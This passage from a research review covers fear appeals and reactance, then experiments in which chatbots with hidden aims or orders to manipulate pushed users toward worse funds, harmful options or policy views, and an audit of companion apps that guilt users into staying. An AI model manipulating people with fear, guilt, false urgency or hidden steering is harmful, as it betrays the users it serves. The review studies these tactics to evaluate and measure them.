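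Epton and colleagues combined experiments of this kind in a 2015 meta-analysis. Self-affirmation increased acceptance of the message by an average d of 0.17, intentions by 0.14 and healthy behaviour by 0.32. These averages come from different sets of studies, which may be why the effect on behaviour is larger than the effect on intentions. The gain in acceptance may be small because a few minutes of writing removes only some of people's defensiveness, or because defensiveness was not the main reason they doubted the message.

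### Whether resistance means the message failed

Researchers often report that a message provoked reactance and conclude that it backfired. Testing that conclusion requires recording both what people felt and what they did afterwards. Most of the useful studies concern cigarette packs.

*Negative affect, message reactance and perceived risk* (Hall, Sheeran and colleagues, 2018) analysed the trial of picture and text warnings that featured in the 2018 dispute. The pictures provoked more reactance and more negative emotion than the text. The researchers measured negative emotion by asking how scared, regretful, on edge, disgusted and sad the warning made people feel. Its correlation with reactance was only 0.03. Smokers who found the warnings upsetting were hardly more likely than others to resent them, which supports treating fear and reactance as separate processes.

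Hall and colleagues calculated the mediated effect of each reaction by multiplying the pictures' effect on the reaction by the reaction's association with intentions to quit. The pictures raised reactance by 0.25 of a standard deviation, and an increase of one standard deviation in reactance was associated with intentions that were 0.17 lower, which gives a mediated effect of −0.04. For negative emotion, the figures were 0.40 and 0.41, which give 0.16. Reactance therefore cancelled about a quarter of the gain through emotion, and on balance the pictures strengthened intentions to quit.

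The pictures also increased attempts to quit, although anyone who had seen only the reactance scores would have predicted a decrease. Brewer, Parada and colleagues (2019) set out to explain the increase in *Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts*.

*Why Smokers Avoid Cigarette Pack Risk Messages* (Hall, Mendel and colleagues, 2018) uses data from that trial and another, in which 719 smokers received messages about either toxic chemicals in smoke or not littering. The table shows the mediated effects from both papers.

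| Outcome | Comparison | Through negative emotion | Through reactance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to quit | Pictures or text | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| Avoiding the message | Pictures or text | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Avoiding the message | Chemicals or litter | 0.12 | None found |

Smokers avoided the messages mostly because the messages upset them, and hardly at all because they felt pressured. In both trials, smokers who avoided the messages more also reported skipping or stubbing out more cigarettes. Hall, Mendel and colleagues conclude that avoiding a pack warning is a sign that the smoker has taken it in.

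That conclusion is plausible, but the trials do not establish it, because smokers who already wanted to quit might have found the pictures more upsetting, hidden their packs more often and smoked less.

In *Does Reactance against Cigarette Warning Labels Matter?*, Cho, Thrasher and colleagues (2016) partly addressed this by following 4,072 smokers in Australia, Canada, Mexico and the US, with surveys every four months. Of those who said they avoided the warnings, 59% reported trying to quit by the next survey, compared with 36% of the rest. After adjusting for earlier attempts, existing intentions, dependence and other differences, avoiders still had 1.63 times the odds of trying to quit.

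Reactance made little difference to quit attempts in their data. Each extra point on a seven-point reactance scale multiplied the odds of trying to quit by 1.04, or by 1.01 to 1.03 after adjustment. Reactance also mattered no more among smokers with low self-efficacy, the group in which Witte's model would predict the most harm.

These results are hard to reconcile with the negative effect of reactance that Hall, Sheeran and colleagues found. Some of the difference may come from the questions used to measure reactance. Cho and colleagues asked only whether smokers felt angry, annoyed or irritated while viewing the warnings, and that anger could be at a tobacco company or at themselves. Smokers in the pack trial also answered questions about whether the warning was overblown and whether it was meant to manipulate them. A smoker who agrees that a warning is overblown has already rejected part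 of it.

Cho and colleagues suggest repetition as another reason. Smokers see the warning many times a day and are unlikely to resist it every time, so later exposures may outweigh the one angry reaction that an experiment records. If so, reactance should weaken a message more when people see it only once.

Evaluators can most safely assume that reactance slightly weakens a message's effect, but doesn't show whether the message persuades or backfires overall. A user who complains that a chatbot is scaremongering may still move their money as it urged. Complaints and angry replies are worth recording, but evaluators also need to measure what users decide.

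### When avoidance keeps people from help

Resistance seems helpful when the message is manipulative. If the crash is made up and the fund is a bad one, Ben loses nothing by closing the app. An evaluator might treat avoidance as a natural safeguard that limits how much harm a frightening chatbot can do.

A frightened person often avoids the whole subject, including the people who could help. In a 2005 article in *The Lancet*, Smith, Pope and Botha reviewed 32 qualitative papers on why people with cancer symptoms delayed seeing a doctor. Fear was one of the main reasons. Some patients feared embarrassment and others feared the disease itself, so they put off the appointment that could have led to treatment. Interviews with patients can't show how common such delays are, and some people see a doctor sooner because they are afraid.

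A frightening message can also make people afraid of something that would help them. In *Perceived threat and fear responses to e-cigarette warning label messages*, Avery, Kalaji and colleagues (2023) showed possible new e-cigarette warnings to 16 focus groups of American adults and teenagers. Most kinds of warning prompted some adults to talk about quitting. But the responses also suggested that the warnings could discourage some smokers from switching to e-cigarettes, even though switching would expose them to fewer harmful substances. Even accurate warnings could therefore leave those smokers worse off. Focus groups only record what people say about a label, so it is unknown whether fewer smokers would switch.

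The encouraging results on avoidance come from cigarette packs, which suit warnings unusually well. A smoker who hides the pack today will buy another with the same picture on it, and already knows that the remedy is to quit. A chatbot user may have only one conversation, and the only instructions may be in a message they are too frightened to finish. For example, a person with crushing chest pain who stops reading at "a heart attack can kill quickly" would miss a later instruction to unlock the front door.

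False alarms can do this kind of harm even when nobody follows the advice. Suppose the invented crash frightens Ben so much that he also stops opening messages from his bank and misses a real fraud alert. If an experiment recorded only whether he switched funds, the chatbot would appear to have had no effect on him. To detect the harm, evaluators would need to check whether frightened users later look at their accounts or seek independent advice. Akbulut and colleagues' finance task already offers participants a meeting with an adviser. If fewer people accepted after a frightening conversation than after a calm one, the fear would have discouraged some of them from getting help, whichever fund they chose.

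## Experiments in which chatbots tried to change decisions

Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. In several experiments, people talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their choice, and the chatbots often succeeded. These experiments provide much less evidence about fear, because in those described here, researchers didn't randomly assign some people to a frightening chatbot and others to a calm one.

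### Policies, funds and supplements

The evaluation by Akbulut and colleagues consisted of nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. It had 3,749 participants in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. The experimenters randomly divided the participants in each study into three groups of roughly equal size. Two groups talked to the model, which had a goal such as getting the participant to oppose a policy. For one of these groups, the experimenters also told the model to use manipulative cues. The third group, which served as the comparison, read cards with written arguments for one side.

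The finance task used the steady fund and the risky fund. In the policy task, participants rated from 0 to 100 their support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a small bonus to a campaign group that the experimenters had invented. In the health task, participants compared two invented supplements, one more powerful and one gentler. They could then ask to consult a health adviser, or give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

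Akbulut and colleagues turned changes of belief into yes-or-no outcomes. They counted a belief as "strengthened" if a participant who started neutral or on the model's side moved at least half of the remaining distance towards full agreement. Someone who supported facial recognition at 60, for example, had to reach 80. They counted a belief as "flipped" if a participant who started on the other side crossed the midpoint.

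The table gives the odds ratios for each group that talked to the model, compared with the group that read cards. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Outcome | Subject | Model with a goal only | Model with a goal and instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Public policy | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
| Strengthened belief | Finance | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
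| Strengthened belief | Health | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Flipped belief | Public policy | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Flipped belief | Finance | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Flipped belief | Health | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Signed petition | Public policy | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Asked for adviser | Finance | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
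| Asked for adviser | Health | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Committed own money | Public policy | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Committed own money | Finance | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Committed own money | Health | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

The model was most persuasive about finance. Among people who had initially preferred the other fund, 35% switched after reading the cards, 62% after talking to the model given only a goal, and 65% after talking to the model instructed to manipulate. The difference between the cards and the model instructed to manipulate is equivalent to a d of 0.68, more than twice the average effect of a fear appeal. The effect on whether people staked their own money was much smaller, with a d of 0.23.

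On health topics, the model given only a goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training kept the model close to its briefing on these topics, and participants did find it repetitive. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from a focus group. They strengthened the beliefs of 58% of the people whose beliefs could be strengthened, compared with 17% for the finance cards. The finance odds ratios are therefore large partly because the finance cards were weak.

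The outcomes in the lower half of the table don't record whether people did what the model urged. For example, the petition always matched the participant's final view, so someone whom the model had annoyed into disagreeing could sign a petition for the opposite side, and the experimenters would still count the signature.

The finance results somewhat ease the worry that persuasion might keep people away from independent help. About 17% of people who read the cards asked to meet a financial adviser, compared with 19% and 20% in the groups that talked to the model. But these figures cover whole conversations, most of which may not have been frightening.

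Participants in India were more likely than those in other countries to act on their final view about health and policy, although their beliefs strengthened less. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not apply in another. However, they combined all three groups for this comparison, including the people who read cards, so the differences may reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or spend a bonus rather than how they respond to a chatbot.

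### What the instruction to manipulate added

A second language model checked the chatbot's replies in the policy conversations for eight cues. These were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency, false promises, pressure to conform, maligning a group of people, raising doubts about the user's surroundings (such as the news media), and raising doubts about the user's own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning were the most common.

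If the cues persuaded people, the group that encountered over three times as many should have changed more. The experimenters assigned the instructions at random, so comparing the two groups fairly tests the instruction's effect. In the policy task, the manipulation group's odds of strengthening their beliefs were about 1.05 times the goal-only group's (interval 0.84 to 1.30), and their odds of flipping their beliefs were 1.15 times the goal-only group's (0.90 to 1.46). The odds ratios were 1.07 for signing the petition (0.91 to 1.26) and 1.01 for donating (0.80 to 1.26). All four intervals include 1, so the instruction may have had no effect.

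The instruction made a significant difference in three of twelve comparisons across the three subjects, all about beliefs. It strengthened more beliefs in finance, and it strengthened and flipped more in health, where flips rose from 41% to 55%. Nobody coded the health transcripts for cues, so the reason is unclear. Participants rated the manipulative version as more knowledgeable about health (3.32 against 2.78 on a five-point scale) and less repetitive, so the instruction may simply have made the model better at conversation.

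These comparisons also cannot rule out an effect of fear. Suppose a frightening reply had the average effect of a fear appeal, 0.29, and the instruction produced such a reply in 30 more of every 100 conversations. The average effect across the group would be 0.3 × 0.29, or about 0.09. All four intervals from the policy task include an effect of that size.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) similarly tested the value of psychological tactics. They gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas with one good option and three harmful ones. Some dilemmas were financial and involved purchases. Others were emotional, such as a conflict with someone, and their harmful options included blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI agents. The first agent tried to help them. The second had a hidden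 aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and the third had the same aim and a set of established manipulation tactics. The table shows how often people moved to a harmful option.

| Agent | Financial dilemmas | Emotional dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8% for the helpful agent and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim. In both sets of figures, the hidden aim did a great deal of harm and the tactics added no visible further harm.

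The experiment was small, though. If the groups were equal in size, each cell of the table represents about 39 people who each faced three dilemmas. The difference of −1.8 percentage points between the two manipulative agents in the financial dilemmas then has an interval at least as wide as −14 to 11. The ratings were also less clear-cut than the choices. In the financial dilemmas, the agent with tactics raised ratings of the harmful option it was promoting by a d of 0.68 compared with the helpful agent, while the agent without tactics raised them by 0.48. In the emotional dilemmas, the agent with tactics raised them by less (0.34) than the agent without tactics (0.56).

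The agent with tactics rarely used unpleasant ones. In the financial dilemmas, it tried to make the user feel good in 29.8% of its replies, tried to make them feel guilty in 2.4% and pressed them to hurry in 3.0%. In the emotional dilemmas, it used guilt in 5.1% of replies and urgency in 0.3%. Sabour and colleagues therefore tested mostly charm and distraction, so their result can't show whether fear would have helped.

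The tactics did make the agent's hidden aim easier to notice. Among people who discussed a purchase, none mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the helpful agent, compared with 13.2% for the agent with a hidden aim and 28.9% for the agent that had both a hidden aim and tactics. Reactance theory predicts some resistance from people who notice such signs, which could have cancelled a benefit from the tactics. Even so, 78.9% of the people who discussed a purchase with the agent that used tactics called it helpful.

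### How far ordinary arguments go

A chatbot may not need emotional pressure to lead people into a bad decision. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested this with a choice that had a provably correct answer. Participants received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how many units, x, to invest each time. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final balance, and Provider B charged 6 units and 3%. The final value of the investment was:

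Provider A: (x − 2) × 0.91 × growth

Provider B: (x − 6) × 0.97 × growth

Growth depends only on the index, so it is the same for A and B. For someone who invested 45 units, the multipliers are 39.1 for A and 37.8 for B, so A is better whatever the market does. For someone who invested 100 units, they are 89.2 and 91.2, so B is better. The better choice changes from A to B at about 67 units.

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better provider. Other investors first talked to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the experimenters randomly assigned to promote one provider. The share choosing the better provider rose to 87% (d = 0.75) when the chatbot promoted it and fell to 34% (d = −0.67) when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The experimenters gave the chatbot no arguments or persuasion tactics. When they asked the model neutrally, it found the better provider 99% of the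 time.

People may have deferred to the chatbot more readily because choosing the wrong provider cost them so little. At the expected rate of growth, the loss was about 4 pence for someone investing 45 units and about 6 pence for someone investing 100 units. An investor with real savings at stake might check the chatbot's calculations.

Human advisers who earned a commission were less persuasive than the chatbot. When they promoted the worse provider, 49% of investors still chose correctly. A smaller group of professional financial advisers were more persuasive than the lay advisers, but less persuasive than the chatbot.

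Greubel and colleagues then searched the transcripts for what explained the chatbot's advantage. The chatbot and the human advisers exchanged similar numbers of messages with investors, used similar arguments (for instance about fees) and made clear recommendations about equally often. The chatbot wrote longer replies in a more analytical style, but such differences explained little of its advantage. Ratings of each conversation's persuasiveness explained considerably more, though not all of it. GPT-5 mini, the model that had given the advice, also produced these ratings, so it may have favored its own style. The ratings also don't show what made a conversation persuasive.

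Telling investors about a conflict of interest did not clearly help. In another version, the chatbot belonged to the investor's bank, and investors knew that the bank could earn a bonus from their choice. When this chatbot promoted the worse provider, 35% chose correctly, almost the same as with the neutral chatbot. The difference of 0.8 points has an interval of about −7 to 9, so a modest protective effect remains possible. The investors also didn't know which provider would earn the bank its bonus, so they had reason to be suspicious but couldn't tell which recommendation to distrust. Greubel and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2026 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which persuasive chatbots led more people to select sponsored products and disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

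Research on political persuasion suggests that chatbots persuade mainly through factual claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Models were more persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A user may therefore be persuaded by many specific claims, some of them false, without feeling any emotional pressure. The strategies tested included storytelling and moral arguments but not fear.

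A fear tactic should be judged by how much it adds to ordinary arguments. If a frightening message added its average effect of 0.29 to the neutral chatbot's case for the worse provider, the share of investors who chose correctly would fall from 34% to about 24%. That drop of about 10 points would matter, but it is much smaller than the 30-point effect the chatbot had already achieved by discussing fees.

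### Appeals to fear and changed beliefs

Only Akbulut and colleagues examined how fear related to what people believed afterwards. They correlated the presence of each cue in a conversation with the participant's outcomes, leaving out cues with too few observations. Conversations were less likely to end in a changed belief when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group of people or sowed doubt about the user's surroundings. No cue was significantly associated with behaviour.

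*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's own summary of the research, introduces the subject with an AI model that uses fear to push someone into a harmful health decision. King later writes that certain tactics may be more likely to lead to harmful outcomes, without naming them. A reader could reasonably assume that fear was one of them, but the correlation for fear was in the opposite direction.

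The correlations come only from the policy conversations, because Akbulut and colleagues had not validated their automatic judge on other subjects. They therefore don't show whether an invented market crash makes a saver switch funds. The lack of any association with behaviour is also hard to interpret, since people could sign a petition for whichever side they ended up on. If fear moved some participants towards the model's view and others away from it, both groups might have become more willing to sign.

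The judge coded the cues less reliably on hard examples than on clear ones. On clear examples labelled by experts, it was right 94.8% of the time. On a harder set, made up largely of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with two human raters only 57.3% of the time. On a small sample of hard cases, agreement between experts and the judge was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between experts and ordinary raters was slightly below chance (−0.046).

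Random coding errors make correlations weaker but don't usually reverse them, so they can't easily explain why fear was correlated with less belief change. They could help explain why no cue was correlated with behaviour. Errors that depend on the conversation are a bigger problem. If the judge tends to label heated arguments as fear-mongering, for example, it will record more fear in conversations with people who disagree.

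### Frightening people who already disagree

The experimenters assigned the model's instructions at random, but its wording in each conversation could depend on the user's replies. A model may use fear appeals after its first arguments fail. Users' resistance would then lead to more fear appeals, and the correlation would be negative even if fear appeals never made anyone harder to persuade.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 200 savers talk to the chatbot about switching funds, half of them open to the idea and half resistant. The chatbot uses fear with 20 of the open savers and 60 of the resistant ones, and fear raises everyone's chance of switching by 10 percentage points.

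| Savers | Switch without fear | Switch with fear |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 48 of 80 (60%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Resistant | 4 of 40 (10%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| All | 52 of 120 (43%) | 26 of 80 (33%) |

Fear raised the switching rate in both rows, but the savers who encountered it switched less often overall. The correlation between fear and switching is −0.11. An evaluator who saw only the bottom row would conclude that frightening people backfires, and might decide that a model's fear tactics are harmless.

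In real conversations, too, how users respond is linked to how much they change their minds. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, includes an exploratory analysis of 238 conversations. Users' beliefs tended to shift more when they engaged without resistance (a rank correlation of 0.25) and less when they rebutted the content (−0.14) or showed emotional signals (−0.24). The correlation for engaging without resistance varied by topic. It was 0.46 in 54 conversations about overwork and −0.17 in 19 about optimisation and achievement, though with so few conversations the second figure could easily be due to chance.

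The explanation also requires that models use more fear with people who resist, and the evidence for this is indirect. Akbulut and colleagues also had the model talk to simulated users, played by another language model, some instructed to accept the model's advice and others to challenge it. When the model had instructions to manipulate, 64.5% of its replies contained a cue, about twice the rate with real people. The rate was 22.3% when the model had only a goal and 1.9% when it was helping the user decide. Akbulut and colleagues think the rates were higher because simulated users behave differently from real ones, which implies that the model's tactics depend on the user. But they could also prompt the model more aggressively when no real person was involved, so the prompts may explain some of the difference.

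The simplest version of the explanation is that the model tried every available tactic on stubborn users. If so, maligning and doubt should have gone with less belief change, as fear did, but both went with more. The explanation could still hold if the model used different tactics with different people. For example, a user who already complains about the media prompts the model to agree that the media can't be trusted, and that user may have been easy to persuade from the start. In that case, neither the negative correlation for fear nor the positive one for doubt would show the tactic's effect.

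Other differences between conversations could also produce the pattern. A longer conversation gives the model more chances to use any cue, and people may talk longer when they disagree. The model may also have appealed to fear more on some policies than others. Innocent people going to jail because of facial recognition is more frightening than a railway going over budget, and opinions on policing may be harder to change.

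Evaluators could check some of this with existing transcripts. They could record how much each user was resisting just before the first appeal to fear, then compare that user with others who were resisting equally at the same point but received a calm reply. If the negative correlation disappeared, resistance would be its likely cause. If it remained, the case that fear puts people off would be stronger, although the users might still differ in ways the transcripts don't show.

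### How the result fits fear appeal theory

Across experiments that randomly assigned frightening messages, the average effect on attitudes was 0.23 standard deviations, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.11 if half the people see the message. If a chatbot mostly frightened people who already disagreed, that pattern could easily mask an effect of this size, as it did in the invented example. The negative correlation therefore doesn't contradict the older evidence.

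The theories also suggest why fear might really have failed in these conversations. Appeals to fear in this evaluation exaggerated real dangers or invented new ones, whereas most health messages describe real ones. Some participants may have noticed the exaggeration and trusted the model less. Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a similar effect for misinformation in *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*. They also point out that earlier research often confused the effect of emotional language with the effect of the claims it accompanied. The chatbot transcripts have the same problem, because a reply that appeals to fear usually makes different factual claims from a calm one.

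Another reason is the lack of a remedy. Akbulut and colleagues coded the danger in a reply but not whether the chatbot offered a way to avert it, and in a policy debate there may be no convincing way. Suppose the chatbot warns a British participant that facial recognition will send innocent people to jail and urges them to oppose it. The harm is severe, but the participant may not expect it to happen to them and may doubt that their opinion or signature will stop it. Witte's model predicts that participants who feel safe will lose interest, and that those who feel threatened but powerless may deny the danger. Even in ordinary fear appeals, messages without an efficacy statement changed attitudes by only 0.14 on average.

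The theories predict a larger effect on a saver who hears about a crash and a safer fund than on someone hearing about policy, because the danger is personal and the remedy takes five minutes. It would be a mistake to assume that the negative correlation found for policy also holds for finance, especially since finance was the subject on which the model persuaded people most.

Reactance could also account for part of the pattern. A chatbot that appeals to guilt accuses the user, and one that appeals to fear often implies that the user has been careless. Maligning and doubt are directed at somebody else, so they may be less likely to make the user defensive. This is speculation, because Akbulut and colleagues didn't measure anger or fear during the conversations. After the policy conversations, participants rated the manipulative version as slightly less balanced than the other version (3.50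 against 3.70 on a five-point scale), but equally helpful.

The evidence is thus compatible with fear repelling people, making no difference, or persuading them about as well as it does in a leaflet. Akbulut and colleagues present the associations as exploratory.

### Randomising fear in a conversation

*The Bots of Persuasion*, the charity experiment, came fairly close to a direct test of fear by varying a chatbot's personality. But a personality affects the whole conversation and isn't a warning about a specific danger. Testing fear requires the experimenter, not the model, to decide who receives the frightening reply.

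An experimenter could do this by letting each conversation run normally for two or three turns, recording the participant's current view, and then choosing the next reply at random. The reply could be calm or frightening, with or without a remedy. All four versions should make the same recommendation and be about the same length. Random assignment would make stubborn participants about equally common in every group. The experimenter could also ask participants right after the reply, before the model could reassure them, how afraid or annoyed they felt.

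The experimenter would also need to control for the model's later replies. If a participant who received the bare warning asked what to do, an unrestricted model would supply the remedy, and the difference between the groups would shrink. The experimenter could have the model withhold further advice until the participant had chosen, or let the conversation continue and count how many people asked. The first design would be a stricter test of the theories, and the second would be closer to how people use chatbots.

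The experiment would need about 190 people who receive a frightening reply and 190 who receive a calm one to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.29 on a rating scale. It would need more than twice as many if the outcome were a donation that only one person in eight would make anyway, as in the policy task. Testing whether the remedy changes the effect of fear could take about 2,600 people in all, which is fewer than the 3,603 who took part in the policy studies alone.

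## Evidence from warnings and apps in real use

In most of the experiments described so far, people saw a message once and answered questions about it the same day. Outside experiments, a smoker sees the warning on a pack many times, usually while wanting a cigarette, and a woman who decides to get vaccinated still has to travel to a clinic. Field trials test whether frightening messages change behaviour under those conditions.

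### Pictures on cigarette packs

*Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) combined 37 experiments with a total of 33,613 people, but only one measured smoking. *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that did, which later featured in the 2018 dispute. For four weeks, 2,149 smokers in California and North Carolina brought their cigarettes to weekly visits, where staff stuck labels on the packs. Half got a picture of a harm of smoking on the top half of the front and back, and the others got one of the existing text warnings on the side.

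During the trial, 40% of smokers with picture warnings stopped smoking for at least a day because they were trying to quit, compared with 34% of those with text warnings. The odds ratio is 1.29 (1.09 to 1.54), equivalent to a d of 0.14. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for a week.

The pictures raised fear by about half a standard deviation, nearly four times their effect on quit attempts. They did not make smokers think harm was more likely, so greater perceived susceptibility can't explain the result. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a review, reports that a later analysis of the trial found almost no change in beliefs or attitudes. But smokers with picture warnings had 1.8 conversations a week about the warning, compared with 1.2 in the text group. An experiment in which people sit alone at a computer would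 miss any effect of those conversations.

Fear may not explain all of the extra quit attempts. The picture labels were also larger and more prominent than the text labels. The smokers reported their own attempts, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

A smaller trial was less encouraging. Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions*, recruited 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit. For three months, the smokers could buy cigarettes in ordinary US packs, blank packs or packs with Australian pictures of gangrene, throat cancer and a sick newborn. Smokers with the picture packs thought about quitting more often than those with ordinary packs. But both groups cut down by about two cigarettes a day, and saliva tests for a breakdown product of nicotine showed no difference.

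After three months, 5.5% of the picture group and 4.7% of the ordinary-pack group had gone 30 days without smoking. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.32 to 3.79, so a benefit as large as the one Brewer and colleagues found is still possible. The two trials also recruited different people, and about a quarter of the smokers in the larger trial had tried to quit in the month before it began. The pictures in that trial may mainly have prompted people who were already considering quitting.

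### Tetanus vaccination in Nigeria

*Psychic vs. Economic Barriers to Vaccine Take-up* (Sato and Takasaki, 2018) tested whether frightening pictures led more women in rural north-eastern Nigeria to get a tetanus vaccine. Interviewers visited women aged 15 to 35 at home and showed them one of two flipcharts. Both explained tetanus and the vaccine, but one added frightening pictures of patients. Each woman then received a voucher for 5, 300 or 800 naira (about 3 cents, $2 or $5.30), which she could redeem at a clinic within a week. The test of the pictures involved 1,660 women who had to accept the vaccine to get the money. An interviewer at the clinic recorded who was vaccinated.

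The pictures made women rate tetanus as more serious and raised their heart rate by 6.55 beats per minute more than the plain flipchart did. The pictures did not increase vaccination, and their estimated effect on it was slightly negative and not significant.

The trial was large enough to detect the average effect of a fear appeal (d = 0.29). About 73% of all the women in the study got vaccinated, and an effect of that size from the pictures would have raised the share to about 82%. With 1,660 women, the margin of error is roughly four percentage points, so a gain of nine points is very unlikely. Money made a much larger difference. Of the women offered 5 naira, 54.8% got vaccinated. Offering 300 naira added 19 points (d ≈ 0.47), and offering 800 added 28 (d ≈ 0.77).

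A later analysis of the same women, *Backfire effect of salient information on vaccine take-up* (2020), suggests that the frightening pictures did some harm that the overall result didn't show. Among the 987 women who had never had a tetanus vaccination, the pictures lowered uptake by 3.7 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. The drop was 7.2 points among those offered only 5 naira. Among women who had been vaccinated before, the pictures had no significant effect.

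The paper's explanation resembles Witte's model. The trip to the clinic cost about 125 naira each way, so a 300-naira voucher covered it but a 5-naira voucher did not. A woman who could not afford to go may have felt unable to protect herself and denied the danger instead.

This is some of the best evidence that a fear appeal can backfire, because it comes from random assignment and recorded behaviour, but it is still uncertain. The researchers had predicted that the pictures would help women who had never been vaccinated, and the differences between cash amounts were not significant. Among women with previous vaccinations, the pictures did worse when the payment was high, which the explanation about cost does not predict.

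### Why field results can be weaker

Laboratory and field results differ partly because the studies use different comparison groups. Many laboratory studies compare a frightening message with no message. In these field trials, everyone received some information about the danger, so the results show only the added effect of frightening pictures.

Acting was also harder than stating an intention. A participant in a laboratory can say they intend to quit smoking without going through withdrawal. The Nigerian women had to give up part of a day and often pay for transport, and a more frightening flipchart didn't reduce the time or the cost.

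Repetition could strengthen or weaken the effects of warnings in real use. Brewer and colleagues estimate that a pack-a-day smoker could see the warning around 600 times in four weeks, and the difference in quit attempts appeared by the second week. Over years, the pictures may become less effective, as they had for some smokers Ozarka and colleagues interviewed.

How researchers measure behaviour may also affect the results. The trial that relied on smokers' own reports found an effect, while the trials that used clinic records or saliva tests did not. Three trials are too few to show that measurement explains the difference. Limbu and Huhmann call for more studies of actual vaccination in natural settings.

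### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Staying in a conversation with a companion app for another minute takes almost no effort, unlike a trip to a clinic. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a working paper, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They did in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, depending on the dataset, and more often in longer ones.

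De Freitas and colleagues then audited six popular apps. In each conversation, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the app's chatbot. The researchers then sent a goodbye and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and two of the researchers coded them by hand.

In the study, 374 of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps (37.4%) were emotionally manipulative. The rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The headline figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a wellness app that produced no such replies in 200 attempts, and including it would lower the figure to 31%. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), that the number was much larger than the team had expected.

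In 34% of the manipulative replies, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In 21% it implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, in 16% it hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, and in 13% it acted as if the user needed its permission to leave. None of these categories is a fear appeal, though the last comes close to a threat.

The audit measures only propensity and does not show why the apps replied as they did. On three of them, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and users create many of the characters on such apps. De Freitas and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or something else.

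### How each reply affected engagement

The researchers next ran three experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In the first, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then had to send a goodbye message. Jessie's reply, chosen at random, was either neutral or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. Participants could then end the conversation by pressing a button or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

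In the missing-out reply, Jessie mentioned having "one more thing" to say. The emotional neglect reply, which combines neediness with an appeal to guilt, began "I exist solely for you, remember?" In the restraint reply, Jessie grabbed the user by the arm. In the pressure reply, Jessie complained that the user was leaving without answering, and in the premature exit reply, Jessie expressed surprise that the user was leaving already.

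The table shows the average number of messages people sent after the reply and how long they stayed. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent | Seconds stayed | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
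| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

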